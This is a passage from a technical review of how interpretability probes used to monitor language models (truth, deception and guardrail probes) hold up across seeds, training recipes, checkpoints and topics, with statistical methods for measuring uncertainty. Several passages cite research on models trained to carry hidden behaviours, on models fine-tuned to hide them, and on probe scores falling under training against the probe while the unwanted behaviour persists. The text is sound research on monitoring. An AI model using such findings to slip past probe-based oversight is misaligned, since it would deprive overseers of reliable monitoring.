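The probes covered seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), word meanings, sentiment and topic. For each model and checkpoint, the researchers trained a new probe on a weighted average of all the layers, with the weights learned during the probe's training. Because these weights could differ between models, the similar scores across seeds don't show that the information was in the same layers, or that a probe from one run would work on another.

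Models with similar scores can also behave differently on individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size had similar accuracy whatever their seed. But when van der Wal and colleagues compared their answers with those of seed 0, agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, the researcher therefore has to collect new labels for every run, because models with the same accuracy get different questions right.

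The two unusual runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size on at least one of four tests. A statistical model of how the weights changed during training identified the same two runs. Neither method used probes, and the probing charts average over all seeds, so it is hard to tell how much the failures affected what probes could read.

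A few seeds can give a rough idea of the typical score, but they can't rule out occasional failures. Two of the ten largest models failed, and someone who picked three of the ten at random would miss both failures 47% of the time, or 22% of the time if they picked five. Combining the variation between runs with the variation between test examples requires a method such as the Multi-Bootstrap.

Most researchers still can't test whether a deception probe on a large model generalises across random seeds. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team had trained ten versions of a model with 7 billion weights but hadn't released the checkpoints.

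### What should stay the same from one run to the next

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding about one model may carry over to another. Trott's examples concern circuits and attention heads, but each axis has a counterpart for probes:

| Axis | What the models have in common | A matching claim about truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job. | A refitted probe separates true from false statements in every run. |
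| Positional | The component is in a similar place. | The probe works best about halfway through the layers in every run. |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training. | The probe's AUROC rises above chance after a similar number of tokens. |
| Relational | The component interacts with others in the same way. | The truth signal always appears just after the layers that identify the statement's subject. |
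| Configurational | The component has a similar geometric arrangement. | After mapping one model onto another, the truth directions line up. |

The spread of scores across refitted probes tests only the functional claim. To test the positional claim, researchers must choose the layer separately for each run and report the layer chosen. Testing the configurational claim requires a map like that of Chen and colleagues.

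Trott compared heads that attend to the preceding token across models and found that they matched closely on the developmental axis but less closely on the positional axis. Curves of the strongest head's attention to the preceding token over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

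Trott's result is a reason not to choose a probe's layer on one seed and use it for all the others. If the best layer differs between seeds, scores will fall on the other seeds even though the information is still present in another layer. The evidence is indirect, because Trott measured where heads attend and didn't test what the model uses that attention for.

### Changing the recipe instead of the seed

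A finding that holds for ten seeds of one training recipe may still fail for another recipe. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing the seed and changing the recipe. They used "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour in order to test methods for finding it. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often.

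They then looked for the behaviour with four tools that work on activations, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The training method strongly affected how easily the tools found the behaviour, and the ranking of the methods changed between behaviours and sometimes between base models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons and more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

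To measure the effect of the seed, Szablewski and colleagues trained each of the seven cake-baking models twice more with the data in a different order. The results barely changed for almost all of them, and even the exceptions varied much less across seeds than results did across training methods.

However, the tools did poorly on the cake-baking models overall, so seeds had less room to affect the results, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the test for the other two behaviours. The new seeds changed only the order of the fine-tuning data, so the test did not measure the effect of pretraining seeds. None of the four tools was a trained probe, though probes read the same kind of activations and could be just as sensitive to the training recipe.

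Another change of recipe, distillation, had an even clearer effect. In distillation, the team trained new models on text written by the original model organisms. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones, although the researchers had tried to match how often each pair showed the behaviour. A researcher who can do only six fine-tuning runs would therefore probably learn more about whether a probe works on fine-tuned models in general by using two seeds for each of three recipes than by using six seeds of one.

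## Splitting by training checkpoint

A checkpoint test compares two points in one model's training. The researcher can either freeze the probe, to test whether the direction it learned at the earlier checkpoint still works at the later one, or refit it, to test whether a probe can still read the property at the later one at all.

Testing both the frozen probe and a refitted one takes little more compute than testing either alone, because most of the compute goes to processing the prompts with each checkpoint. The researcher uses the same training and test prompts for both, then compares the frozen probe's score (c₁ → c₂) with its original score (c₁ → c₁) and with the refitted probe's score (c₂ → c₂). Labels that depend on the model's own answers need redoing at c₂, as they do for a new training run.

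### Four possible outcomes

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What this suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The old direction still separates the classes. | Does the old threshold still give the intended false alarm rate? |
| Falls | Holds | A probe can still read the property, but it needs new weights. | Would correcting for a shift in the average activation be enough? |
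| Falls | Falls | The property has become harder to read at this layer and token position. | Do other layers work? Do the labels still describe the model? |
| Holds | Falls | Something probably went wrong in refitting. | Did the new probe have enough training data and a suitable penalty? |

Even in the first outcome, the probe may need a new threshold. After one kind of model update in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, refitting the probe changed AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the frozen probe's false alarm rate had moved away from the target.

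The second outcome seems to be common. The same paper cites Duan's finding that retraining probes on the updated model recovered a median, across 42 cases, of 98% of the AUROC that frozen probes had lost.

When the original and refitted probes both score worse at a later checkpoint, the model may have stopped doing what they detect. Suppose a dataset labels an answer "deceptive" whenever the system prompt asked for a lie, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer honestly anyway. A good deception probe should then score badly on those labels, whether or not the researcher refits it.

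The fourth outcome is odd because refitting could have produced the frozen probe's weights, so with plenty of data the refitted probe should do at least about as well. A small advantage for the frozen probe may be chance. A large advantage suggests a problem, such as too few training examples or a frozen probe that has already seen the test prompts.

Developers need to be especially careful when they train a model against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

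### A worked case from reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts which of 25 possible tasks is correct from the activation at the end of the question.

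The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over training. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint also started at 0.864 but fell only to 0.792.

Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that the fixed probe became less compatible with later checkpoints. They do not attribute 0.072 to information the model lost and the remaining 0.078 to the direction rotating, and there are good reasons not to.

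The refitted probe measures only what a linear classifier can learn from a limited number of examples at one place in the network. If its accuracy falls, the information may still be in the model, but in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Nor does the gap between the two probes measure rotation. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 for a long statement and −2 for a short one. A probe with w = (1, 0) is perfect. Further training then adds the second number to the first:

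| Statement | Activation before | Activation after | Frozen score, w = (1, 0) | Refitted score, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, short | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, long | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, short | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.75 because it now ranks a long false statement above a short true one. The refitted probe subtracts the length, and its AUROC returns to 1. Length now interferes with the frozen probe, but the direction from false to true hasn't rotated, because the average true statement is still at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0).

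Even the refitted probe's decline is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper, apparently on the same training run, a refitted probe shows no clear trend over 2,400 steps. Over the same steps, the model's accuracy on the task falls from 0.590 to 0.510.

### From earlier to later pretraining

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested frozen probes over much longer stretches of training. They used the probes to predict a checkpoint's benchmark results without generating answers, which cut the time per evaluation from about an hour to three minutes. The probe takes the model's activations on a question as input and predicts what share of the model's sampled answers would be correct.

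Their best design, the Submodel probe, isn't linear. It is a small transformer that runs alongside the language model and takes in the model's activations layer by layer:

z(layer k) = transformer layer(z(layer k−1) + W(k)·h(layer k))

Here h is the language model's activation, z is the probe's internal state, and W(k) is a learned matrix that converts one to the size of the other. The probe predicts from z at the last token, so it can combine information from many layers and all the tokens in the question. Most probes described so far read a single activation.

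On OLMo 3 7B, a Submodel probe trained after 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.764 on six benchmarks. On the last checkpoint, at least 1.2 million steps later, the same probe scored 0.751. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Apertus 8B, where they also refitted the probe at every checkpoint, including the last:

| Apertus checkpoint (steps) | Probe frozen at 400,000 steps | Refitted probe | Gap |
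|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.010 |
| 1,194,000 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.006 |
| 1,670,000 | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.013 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.023 |
| 2,400,000 | 0.747 | 0.771 | 0.024 |
| 2,627,000 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.043 |

At 800,000 steps, a refitted probe did almost as badly as the frozen one, so success was harder to predict at that checkpoint for any probe of this kind. Without the refitted scores, the frozen probe would seem to have gone stale between 400,000 and 800,000 steps and then partly recovered. The gap between the two scores mostly grows with distance and is widest at the end, when the frozen score looks fairly good. Measuring how stale a probe is therefore requires comparing it with a refitted probe at the same checkpoint, as well as with its own earlier score.

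Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correctness is an invariant property of the model's architecture. That goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from a single pretraining run for each of these two models. The result also depends on the probe. Another of their designs makes small changes to the language model's weights, and its AUROC on OLMo 3 fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between 200,000 steps and the last checkpoint. Their linear probe scored 0.581 at 800,000 steps, compared with 0.789 for the Submodel probe, and they give no results for transferring the linear probe to another checkpoint.

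A probe could also transfer well just by recognising hard questions, since questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the next. One of their experiments suggests that this partly explains the transfer. They added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step OLMo checkpoint, which lowered its average benchmark score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still separated easier questions from harder ones, with an AUROC of 0.760, but its prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop. A baseline given only the question text would show how much of the AUROC comes from difficulty.

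### From a base model to its post-trained version

How well a frozen probe works on later checkpoints may depend on which tokens it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text and the question of whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock trained some probes on the tokens of the text and others on the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Each probe trained on one version of a model was then applied to the other version.

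Laubrock measures performance by d′, a rescaled AUROC on which 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and 2 to about 0.92. On the tokens of the text, swapping probes lowered d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of the probes already had the maximum score on two of the three collections of texts, which could have hidden a loss. On the third collection, where a loss would have been visible, the largest was only 0.16.

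On the last token, the average loss in d′ was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A loss of 1 would, for example, lower a probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Refitted probes also did worse there after post-training in four of the six model families, on at least one collection of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, d′ fell by 0.90 on textbook summaries. OLMo 2 showed no such decline. Post-training therefore rearranged the activations at the last token, and in some models it also made authorship harder for a probe to detect there.

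Laubrock rescaled each version's activations by that version's own average and spread, so the test kept only the probe's direction frozen. A company that also kept the old average and spread might see a larger drop in performance. The rescaling needs no labels, so it is an easy repair to try before refitting the probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a similar repair for compressed models, in which centring a frozen probe's inputs on the new average activation reversed most of the drop in the share of positives it detected.

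It is also unclear whether a deception probe applied to the tokens of a text would keep working across checkpoints as well as the authorship probes did. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated human from AI texts at least as well as those probes. The two kinds of text differ mainly in wording, and post-training may do little to change how a model represents wording.

### When fine-tuning is meant to change beliefs

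In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how a frozen truth probe drifts when researchers deliberately change a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present an invented AI company as real. They either trained the post-trained model directly or used "grafting", which means training the base model and then adding the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

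The probes were logistic regressions trained on 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, using activations from the unmodified model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four versions of the fine-tuning, each of which taught a different odd behaviour:

| Test of the frozen probe | Unmodified | Grafted | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, plain statements | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
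| Qwen3-14B, same but with a generic system prompt | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B, real against unreal people, places and things | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, plain statements | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, same but with a generic system prompt | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real against unreal people, places and things | 0.843 | 0.829 | 0.819 |

The scores on plain statements are probably too high. The probe's perfect score on the unmodified model matches its score on the data it was trained on. When Nutter and colleagues held out one of the four kinds of statement at a time, the probe's average score on Qwen3-14B was 0.947. The small drift on plain statements therefore seems to show mainly that the probe can still classify statements it has already seen.

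The drop from 0.844 to 0.649 on Qwen3-14B may mean that the probe no longer reads the model accurately after further training. Or the model itself may have become worse at distinguishing what exists from what doesn't, in which case the probe is working. Ordinary facts serve as a control, because training on documents about an invented company should not change how the model represents Spanish vocabulary. On those facts the drop was 0.082 with a system prompt and 0.020 without, so an outdated probe may explain part of the 0.195 drop but probably not most of it.

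The model's own answers show the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, the model gave "real" a probability 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones. The difference was 31 points after direct fine-tuning and 70 points after grafting.

A frozen probe with a control set of unrelated facts is a better measure of a change in belief than a refitted probe. Even if the model had come to treat both Marie Curie and Sherlock Holmes as real, a refitted probe might learn to separate them by some difference other than whether they existed.

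Drift doesn't always get worse with more training. Nutter and colleagues trained the directly fine-tuned Qwen models a second time, teaching them to hide their odd behaviours. With one method, the frozen probe's AUROC for distinguishing real from unreal entities rose from 0.649 to 0.907, higher than on the unmodified model.

### Ten checkpoints are not ten independent tests

A checkpoint saved at step 1,000,000 shares its first 900,000 steps with the one saved at step 900,000. They have the same initial weights and have seen nearly all the same data in the same order, so any peculiarity of the run is likely to appear in both. One can write a probe's score at step t as

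score(t) = μ + u + e(t)

where μ is the average for this training recipe, u is how far this particular run differs from it, and e(t) is the variation from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose u has a standard deviation of 0.03 and e(t) one of 0.01. A researcher who treats ten checkpoints as independent will report a standard error of 0.01/√10, or about 0.003. But u is the same in all ten, so as an estimate of μ their average has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.01²/10), which is about 0.03. Adding checkpoints never reduces u. That takes more runs, such as the ten per model size in PolyPythias.

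Tests for a trend have a related problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a p-value of 0.0004 for the frozen probe's decline. This matches a test on seven checkpoints whose scores fall at every step, since only 2 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven scores fall or rise throughout. That test assumes every order is equally likely when there is no trend. But each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, so its score may depend on the previous score. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all six steps would go the same way 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. The decline is still more likely than not to be real, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the p-value of 0.0004 were correct.

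Laubrock avoids a similar mistake when analysing the models' answers. The 18 comparisons between base and post-trained models came from only six model families, with three collections of texts each, so Laubrock's main test uses the six family averages and gives p = 0.012. A test that treated the 18 comparisons as more nearly independent gave p = 0.003, which Laubrock considers probably too optimistic.

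Published checkpoints may be identical. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one size of Pythia because of duplicate weights, which anyone can detect by comparing the files.

Neighbouring checkpoints are so alike that a probe can easily pass a test across them, and a result means little unless the report states how far apart the checkpoints were. The report should give both the number of steps and the training stages between them, because a step of pretraining and a step of reinforcement learning can change a model in very different ways.

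In OLMo 2 7B, the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's refitted probe rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference training and reinforcement learning. A researcher who compared only the last two checkpoints could truthfully report that the probe's accuracy was stable "during post-training", but would miss the large rise during supervised fine-tuning.

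### When accuracy stays flat

A refitted probe can keep the same accuracy while the activations it reads change considerably. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) refitted probes at 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B. The main probe separates morally loaded sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy was 0.942 at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000, so judging by accuracy alone, little appears to have changed between those steps.

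A harder test shows that the model was still learning well after the easier probe had stopped improving. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. The pairs have four kinds of construction, and the probe was trained on three and tested on the fourth. Accuracy was 0.78 at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000.

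Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise a probe tolerates. Accuracy records only which side of the probe's boundary an example falls on, whereas noise tolerance also depends on how far away it is. For a linear probe, the distance of a correctly classified example from the boundary is

m = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the activation, the probability that the example crosses the boundary is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, an example at a distance of 2 crosses about 2% of the time, and one at a distance of 0.5 about 31% of the time. Without noise, the probe classifies both correctly.

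The "critical noise" is the noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, its average over layers fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Most of this drop was due to the scale of the activations rather than a more fragile representation. If all of a model's activations shrink by half, the distances between them also halve, and so does the noise that a refitted probe can tolerate. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

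One difference remained after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the same early checkpoint on three kinds of text, and the probes' best accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 for all three models. But the model trained on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" had a rescaled critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference between this model and the one trained on fables and fairy tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

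Laubrock's results on negated statements are a clearer example. Probes trained on negated city statements scored perfectly on held-out ones in both the base and the final version of Apertus. Laubrock also trained probes on plain city statements at each checkpoint and tested them on the negated ones. Before supervised fine-tuning, their d′ was −1.43, an AUROC of about 0.16, so they mostly ranked false statements above true ones. After fine-tuning, their d′ was 3.05, an AUROC of about 0.98. Someone who followed only the probes trained on negated statements would have missed this change.

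## Combining the splits and measuring uncertainty

The most common mistake in combining families, seeds and checkpoints is to treat every row of data as a separate example. Suppose a researcher has 500 prompts in 5 content families, and 40 versions of a language model from 10 fine-tuning runs with different seeds and 4 checkpoints per run. Running every prompt through every version gives 20,000 rows of activations, but these rows come from only 500 prompts and 5 families.

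Splitting the rows at random puts the same prompts in both the training and the test data. Each test row shares its prompt with 39 other rows, and if 80% of the rows go into training, about 31 of those 39 will be in the training data. All the versions come from one base model, so their activations are probably similar, and a probe can score well just by memorising the labels of individual prompts.

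Keeping each prompt on one side of the split solves this problem, but the standard error can still understate the uncertainty. If the probe is 90% accurate, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20,000), or 0.2 percentage points, for 20,000 independent rows, and 1.3 points for 500 independent prompts. Neither figure accounts for how much the accuracy would change with five other families, and that change can be much larger.

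### Laying out a crossed design

A crossed design tests every combination of family, seed and checkpoint. For each combination, the researcher fits a probe on the other four families, then scores it on the held-out family at the same checkpoint and at each later one. The researcher also holds out some prompts from the four training families, so every probe has a score on familiar content. With 5 families, 10 seeds and 4 checkpoints, this requires 200 probes and produces 500 scores on held-out families, 300 of them for frozen probes at later checkpoints.

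Crossing the splits lets the researcher tell their effects apart. If two families ran only on seed 1 and the other three only on seed 2, a difference between the two groups could come from the families or from the seeds.

Fitting 200 logistic regressions is cheap, but training 10 models may not be. A researcher who can't afford the whole design should keep at least four kinds of score. These are invented AUROCs:

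| | Original checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from familiar families | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Held-out family | 0.85 | 0.70 |

At the original checkpoint, moving to a held-out family lowers the probe's score by 0.10. On familiar families, moving to the later checkpoint lowers it by 0.02. With both changes, the probe scores 0.70, which is 0.13 below the 0.83 it would score if the two drops simply added up. This gap is an interaction, which means that the effect of one change depends on the other.

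Intermediate checkpoints are usually the best to drop first, because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar. Keeping at least two seeds is worthwhile because it lets the researcher check whether an interaction recurs in another run. If there are many seeds but too little compute to run every prompt through each, the researcher can rotate them, testing family 1 on seeds 1 and 2, family 2 on seeds 2 and 3, and so on. With five families and five seeds, this takes 10 combinations instead of 25. It gives a fair estimate of the average effect of each family and seed, but leaves almost no data for separating interactions from noise.

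### Changing the topic and the checkpoint together

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested truth probes on a new dataset and a new checkpoint at once. They used six datasets of true and false statements, training each probe on five and testing it on the sixth. Their probes use Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions of Mistral-7B:

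| Held-out dataset | Trained on base, tested on base | Trained on instruct, tested on instruct | Trained on base, tested on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 93.78 | 95.90 | 95.82 |
| Spanish translations | 83.71 | 84.11 | 88.83 |
| Inventors | 91.08 | 87.93 | 90.23 |
| Animal classes | 98.78 | 99.09 | 98.93 |
| Chemical symbols | 75.22 | 79.87 | 84.19 |
| General facts | 75.10 | 76.09 | 76.27 |

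For cities, 93.78 is the accuracy of a probe trained on the other five datasets in the base model and tested on statements about cities in the same model. In the earlier notation, this is R(O → C, 1 → 1, base → base), where O is the other five datasets and C is cities. The 95.90 is for a probe refitted on the instruct model, again without cities, which is R(O → C, 1 → 1, instruct → instruct). The 95.82 is for the joint test, R(O → C, 1 → 1, base → instruct), which applies the frozen base-model probe to a new topic and a new checkpoint at once. It is 0.08 points lower than the refitted probe's accuracy, a difference of about one of the 1,496 statements about cities.

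The table has no score for familiar content, such as the accuracy of a probe trained on some of the city statements and tested on others. Every probe was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, so the table can't show how much accuracy drops on a new dataset. The 75.22 for chemical symbols, for example, could be low because training on the other five datasets transfers poorly to this one. It could also be low because the base model hasn't learned the symbols well, in which case a probe trained on them would do badly too. The table also can't show whether the change of checkpoint matters more on new topics than on familiar ones.

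Du and colleagues don't report how much the accuracies vary between runs. They probably did several runs, because an accuracy of 99.09% on the 164 statements about animals means getting 162.5 of them right, which is impossible in a single run.

Their results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the effect of a checkpoint can vary greatly between families. On cities, the accuracy of the frozen probe rose from 81.06% on the base model to 95.91% on the instruct model. On animal classes, it fell from 97.20% to 96.46%. Some of the rise may come from scores shifting relative to the threshold rather than from a better ranking, and AUROCs would help settle this. Either way, a study that used only one of these datasets would have been misleading about how instruction tuning affects the probe.

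### Seeds matter more on unfamiliar text

Seeds can interact with families as well. Stacey and colleagues, whose ProbeDrift framework tests probes at increasing distances from their training data, repeated part of their experiment with five seeds. They don't specify what the seeds changed, but the language model stayed the same. The results below are for SciQ, a set of science questions, on their PRR scale, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect:

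| Training data | Middle layer, mean | Middle layer, standard deviation | Last layer, mean | Last layer, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and a different task | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

Reporting the "±0.03" measured on familiar text would understate the spread on a different task by a factor of three for the middle layer and six for the last. With only five seeds, each estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a factor of two, but the spread grows in the same order in both layers.

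Results from a single seed can therefore be most misleading when the probe is tested on data least like its training data. When a probe on the last layer was tested on a different task, it scored −0.33 with the seed that Stacey and colleagues used for their main results, which suggests that it ranks answers in reverse. But the average over five seeds was −0.02, which suggests that the probe learned nothing useful for the new task.

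Averaging over three test datasets lowered the middle layer's standard deviations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. This is roughly what we would expect if the seed's effects were independent across datasets, since a standard deviation of 0.10 would then fall to 0.10/√3, or about 0.06. A seed that does well on one unfamiliar dataset is therefore not necessarily good in general.

A simple case shows how the spread across seeds can grow on a new family. Suppose an activation has two features that are both 1 for positive examples and both −1 for negative ones in the training families. A probe with weights (a, 1 − a) then scores positive examples 1 and negative examples −1, whatever the value of a. In a new family, the second feature has the opposite sign. A positive example now scores a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 and a negative one scores 1 − 2a, so the AUROC is 1 if a is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. If the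 probe's random starting weights determine a, every seed will have an AUROC of 1 on the training families, but any seed that gives a value of a below 0.5 will have an AUROC of 0 on the new family.

Researchers knew of this problem in fine-tuned models before they began studying it in probes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Their explanation is that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and different runs end up at different ones.

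Sellam and colleagues found a milder version of this effect for pretraining seeds. On ordinary examples of the same task, pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on 93.6% of answers when they came from the same pretraining run and 90.1% when they came from different runs. On the hard examples from the test set that McCoy and colleagues used, agreement was 88.3% for the same run and 81.9% for different runs, so the gap nearly doubled, from 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

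### The variance of an average score

To combine the variation between families with the variation between seeds, write the score for family f and seed s as

score(f, s) = μ + a(f) + b(s) + g(f, s) + e(f, s)

Here μ is the average over all possible families and seeds, a(f) is how much easier or harder family f is than average, and b(s) is how much better or worse seed s is than average. The interaction g(f, s) is the effect specific to that seed on that family, and e(f, s) is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts.

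Now average the scores over F families and S seeds. The result contains the average of F values of a, which has variance σ²(family)/F. It also contains the average of S values of b, with variance σ²(seed)/S. Each combination has its own g and e, so the average contains F × S of each. If all these deviations are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the mean ≈ σ²(family)/F + σ²(seed)/S + [σ²(interaction) + σ²(sampling)]/(F × S)

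In a crossed design, every seed uses the same prompts, so part of the sampling error is the same for all seeds. For example, a misleadingly worded prompt may cause probe errors in every version of the model. With F families and n prompts per family, this adds σ²(prompt)/(F × n) to the variance, which extra seeds don't reduce.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between families and 0.01 between seeds, and ignore the interaction and sampling terms. With 5 families and 10 seeds, a researcher who includes only the variation between seeds gets a standard error of 0.01/√10, or about 0.003. Including the variation between families as well gives √(0.10²/5 + 0.01²/10), or about 0.045, which is 14 times as large.

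| Families | Seeds | Standard error from seeds only | Standard error from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Adding 15 families halves the standard error, while adding 90 seeds leaves it almost unchanged. Including an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.03 would barely affect these figures, because the formula divides its variance by at least 50.

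The terms to include depend on the claim. A company that deploys one model can leave out the seed term, and a researcher whose claim covers only the five families tested can leave out the family term. A company may also care less about the probe's average performance than about how it will do on the next new kind of text. With only five families from which to estimate the spread between families, a 95% interval is about ±0.12 for the average and about ±0.30 for one new family.

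The researcher usually has to estimate the standard deviations from the data. The easiest method is to average each family's scores over the seeds, take the standard deviation of the five averages, and divide by √5. This gives the family part of the standard error. Averaging each seed's scores over the families in the same way gives the seed part. Both parts include the interaction and sampling noise, so adding their variances counts that term twice, and the researcher should subtract it once.

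The spread between seeds can come partly from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this part from the rest, using 1,000 runs of each of two BERT models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

 

The test error of the smaller model, BERT-Base, had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was 0.21. About 93% of the variance therefore came from particular runs happening to do well on particular test examples. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread reflected real differences between runs.

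### Shared training data and ordered checkpoints

The formula assumes that the families' scores are independent, but the training sets in leave-one-family-out overlap, which is the problem Tsatsos warned about. With five families, any two probes share three of their four training families, so one bad shortcut can lower several scores together. If the scores of any two folds have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error in the example is 0.10 × √((1 + 4 × 0.2)/5), or 0.06, instead of 0.045. A single set of folds isn't enough to estimate this correlation, so the researcher should treat 0.045 as a minimum.

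With enough families, one can avoid the problem by training a single probe on half the families and testing it on the other half. The spread between the test families then gives a fair standard error for that probe, but the probe has less varied training data.

Checkpoints need different treatment because they are ordered points along a training run, not a random sample. A term such as σ²(checkpoint)/4 would therefore have no clear meaning. Instead, the researcher can choose two checkpoints, calculate the change in score between them for each family and seed, and apply the formula to those changes.

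Measuring the change within each family also removes the differences in difficulty between families. In the Mistral results of Du and colleagues, the frozen probe was on average 2.8 points more accurate on the instruct model than on the base model. If the two averages had come from unrelated sets of six datasets, the standard error of this difference would be 5.2 points. Calculating the change for each dataset first reduces it to 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the rise could be due to chance, but a large average loss on datasets like these is unlikely.

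### The Multi-Bootstrap

The formula works best for simple averages. For other cases, Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling both seeds and test examples. Applied to probes refitted on several model seeds, it works like this:

1. Make a table of the probes' outputs, with a row for each test prompt and a column for each seed.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has, with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
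3. Draw as many rows as the table has in the same way, and use these rows for every column drawn.
4. Calculate the score for each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Use the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% as an approximate 95% interval.

If each pretraining run has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher averages over them within each draw instead of giving each fine-tuning run its own column. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for large numbers of seeds and examples when the score is an average over examples, such as accuracy. They expect it to work for AUROC too but haven't proved it.

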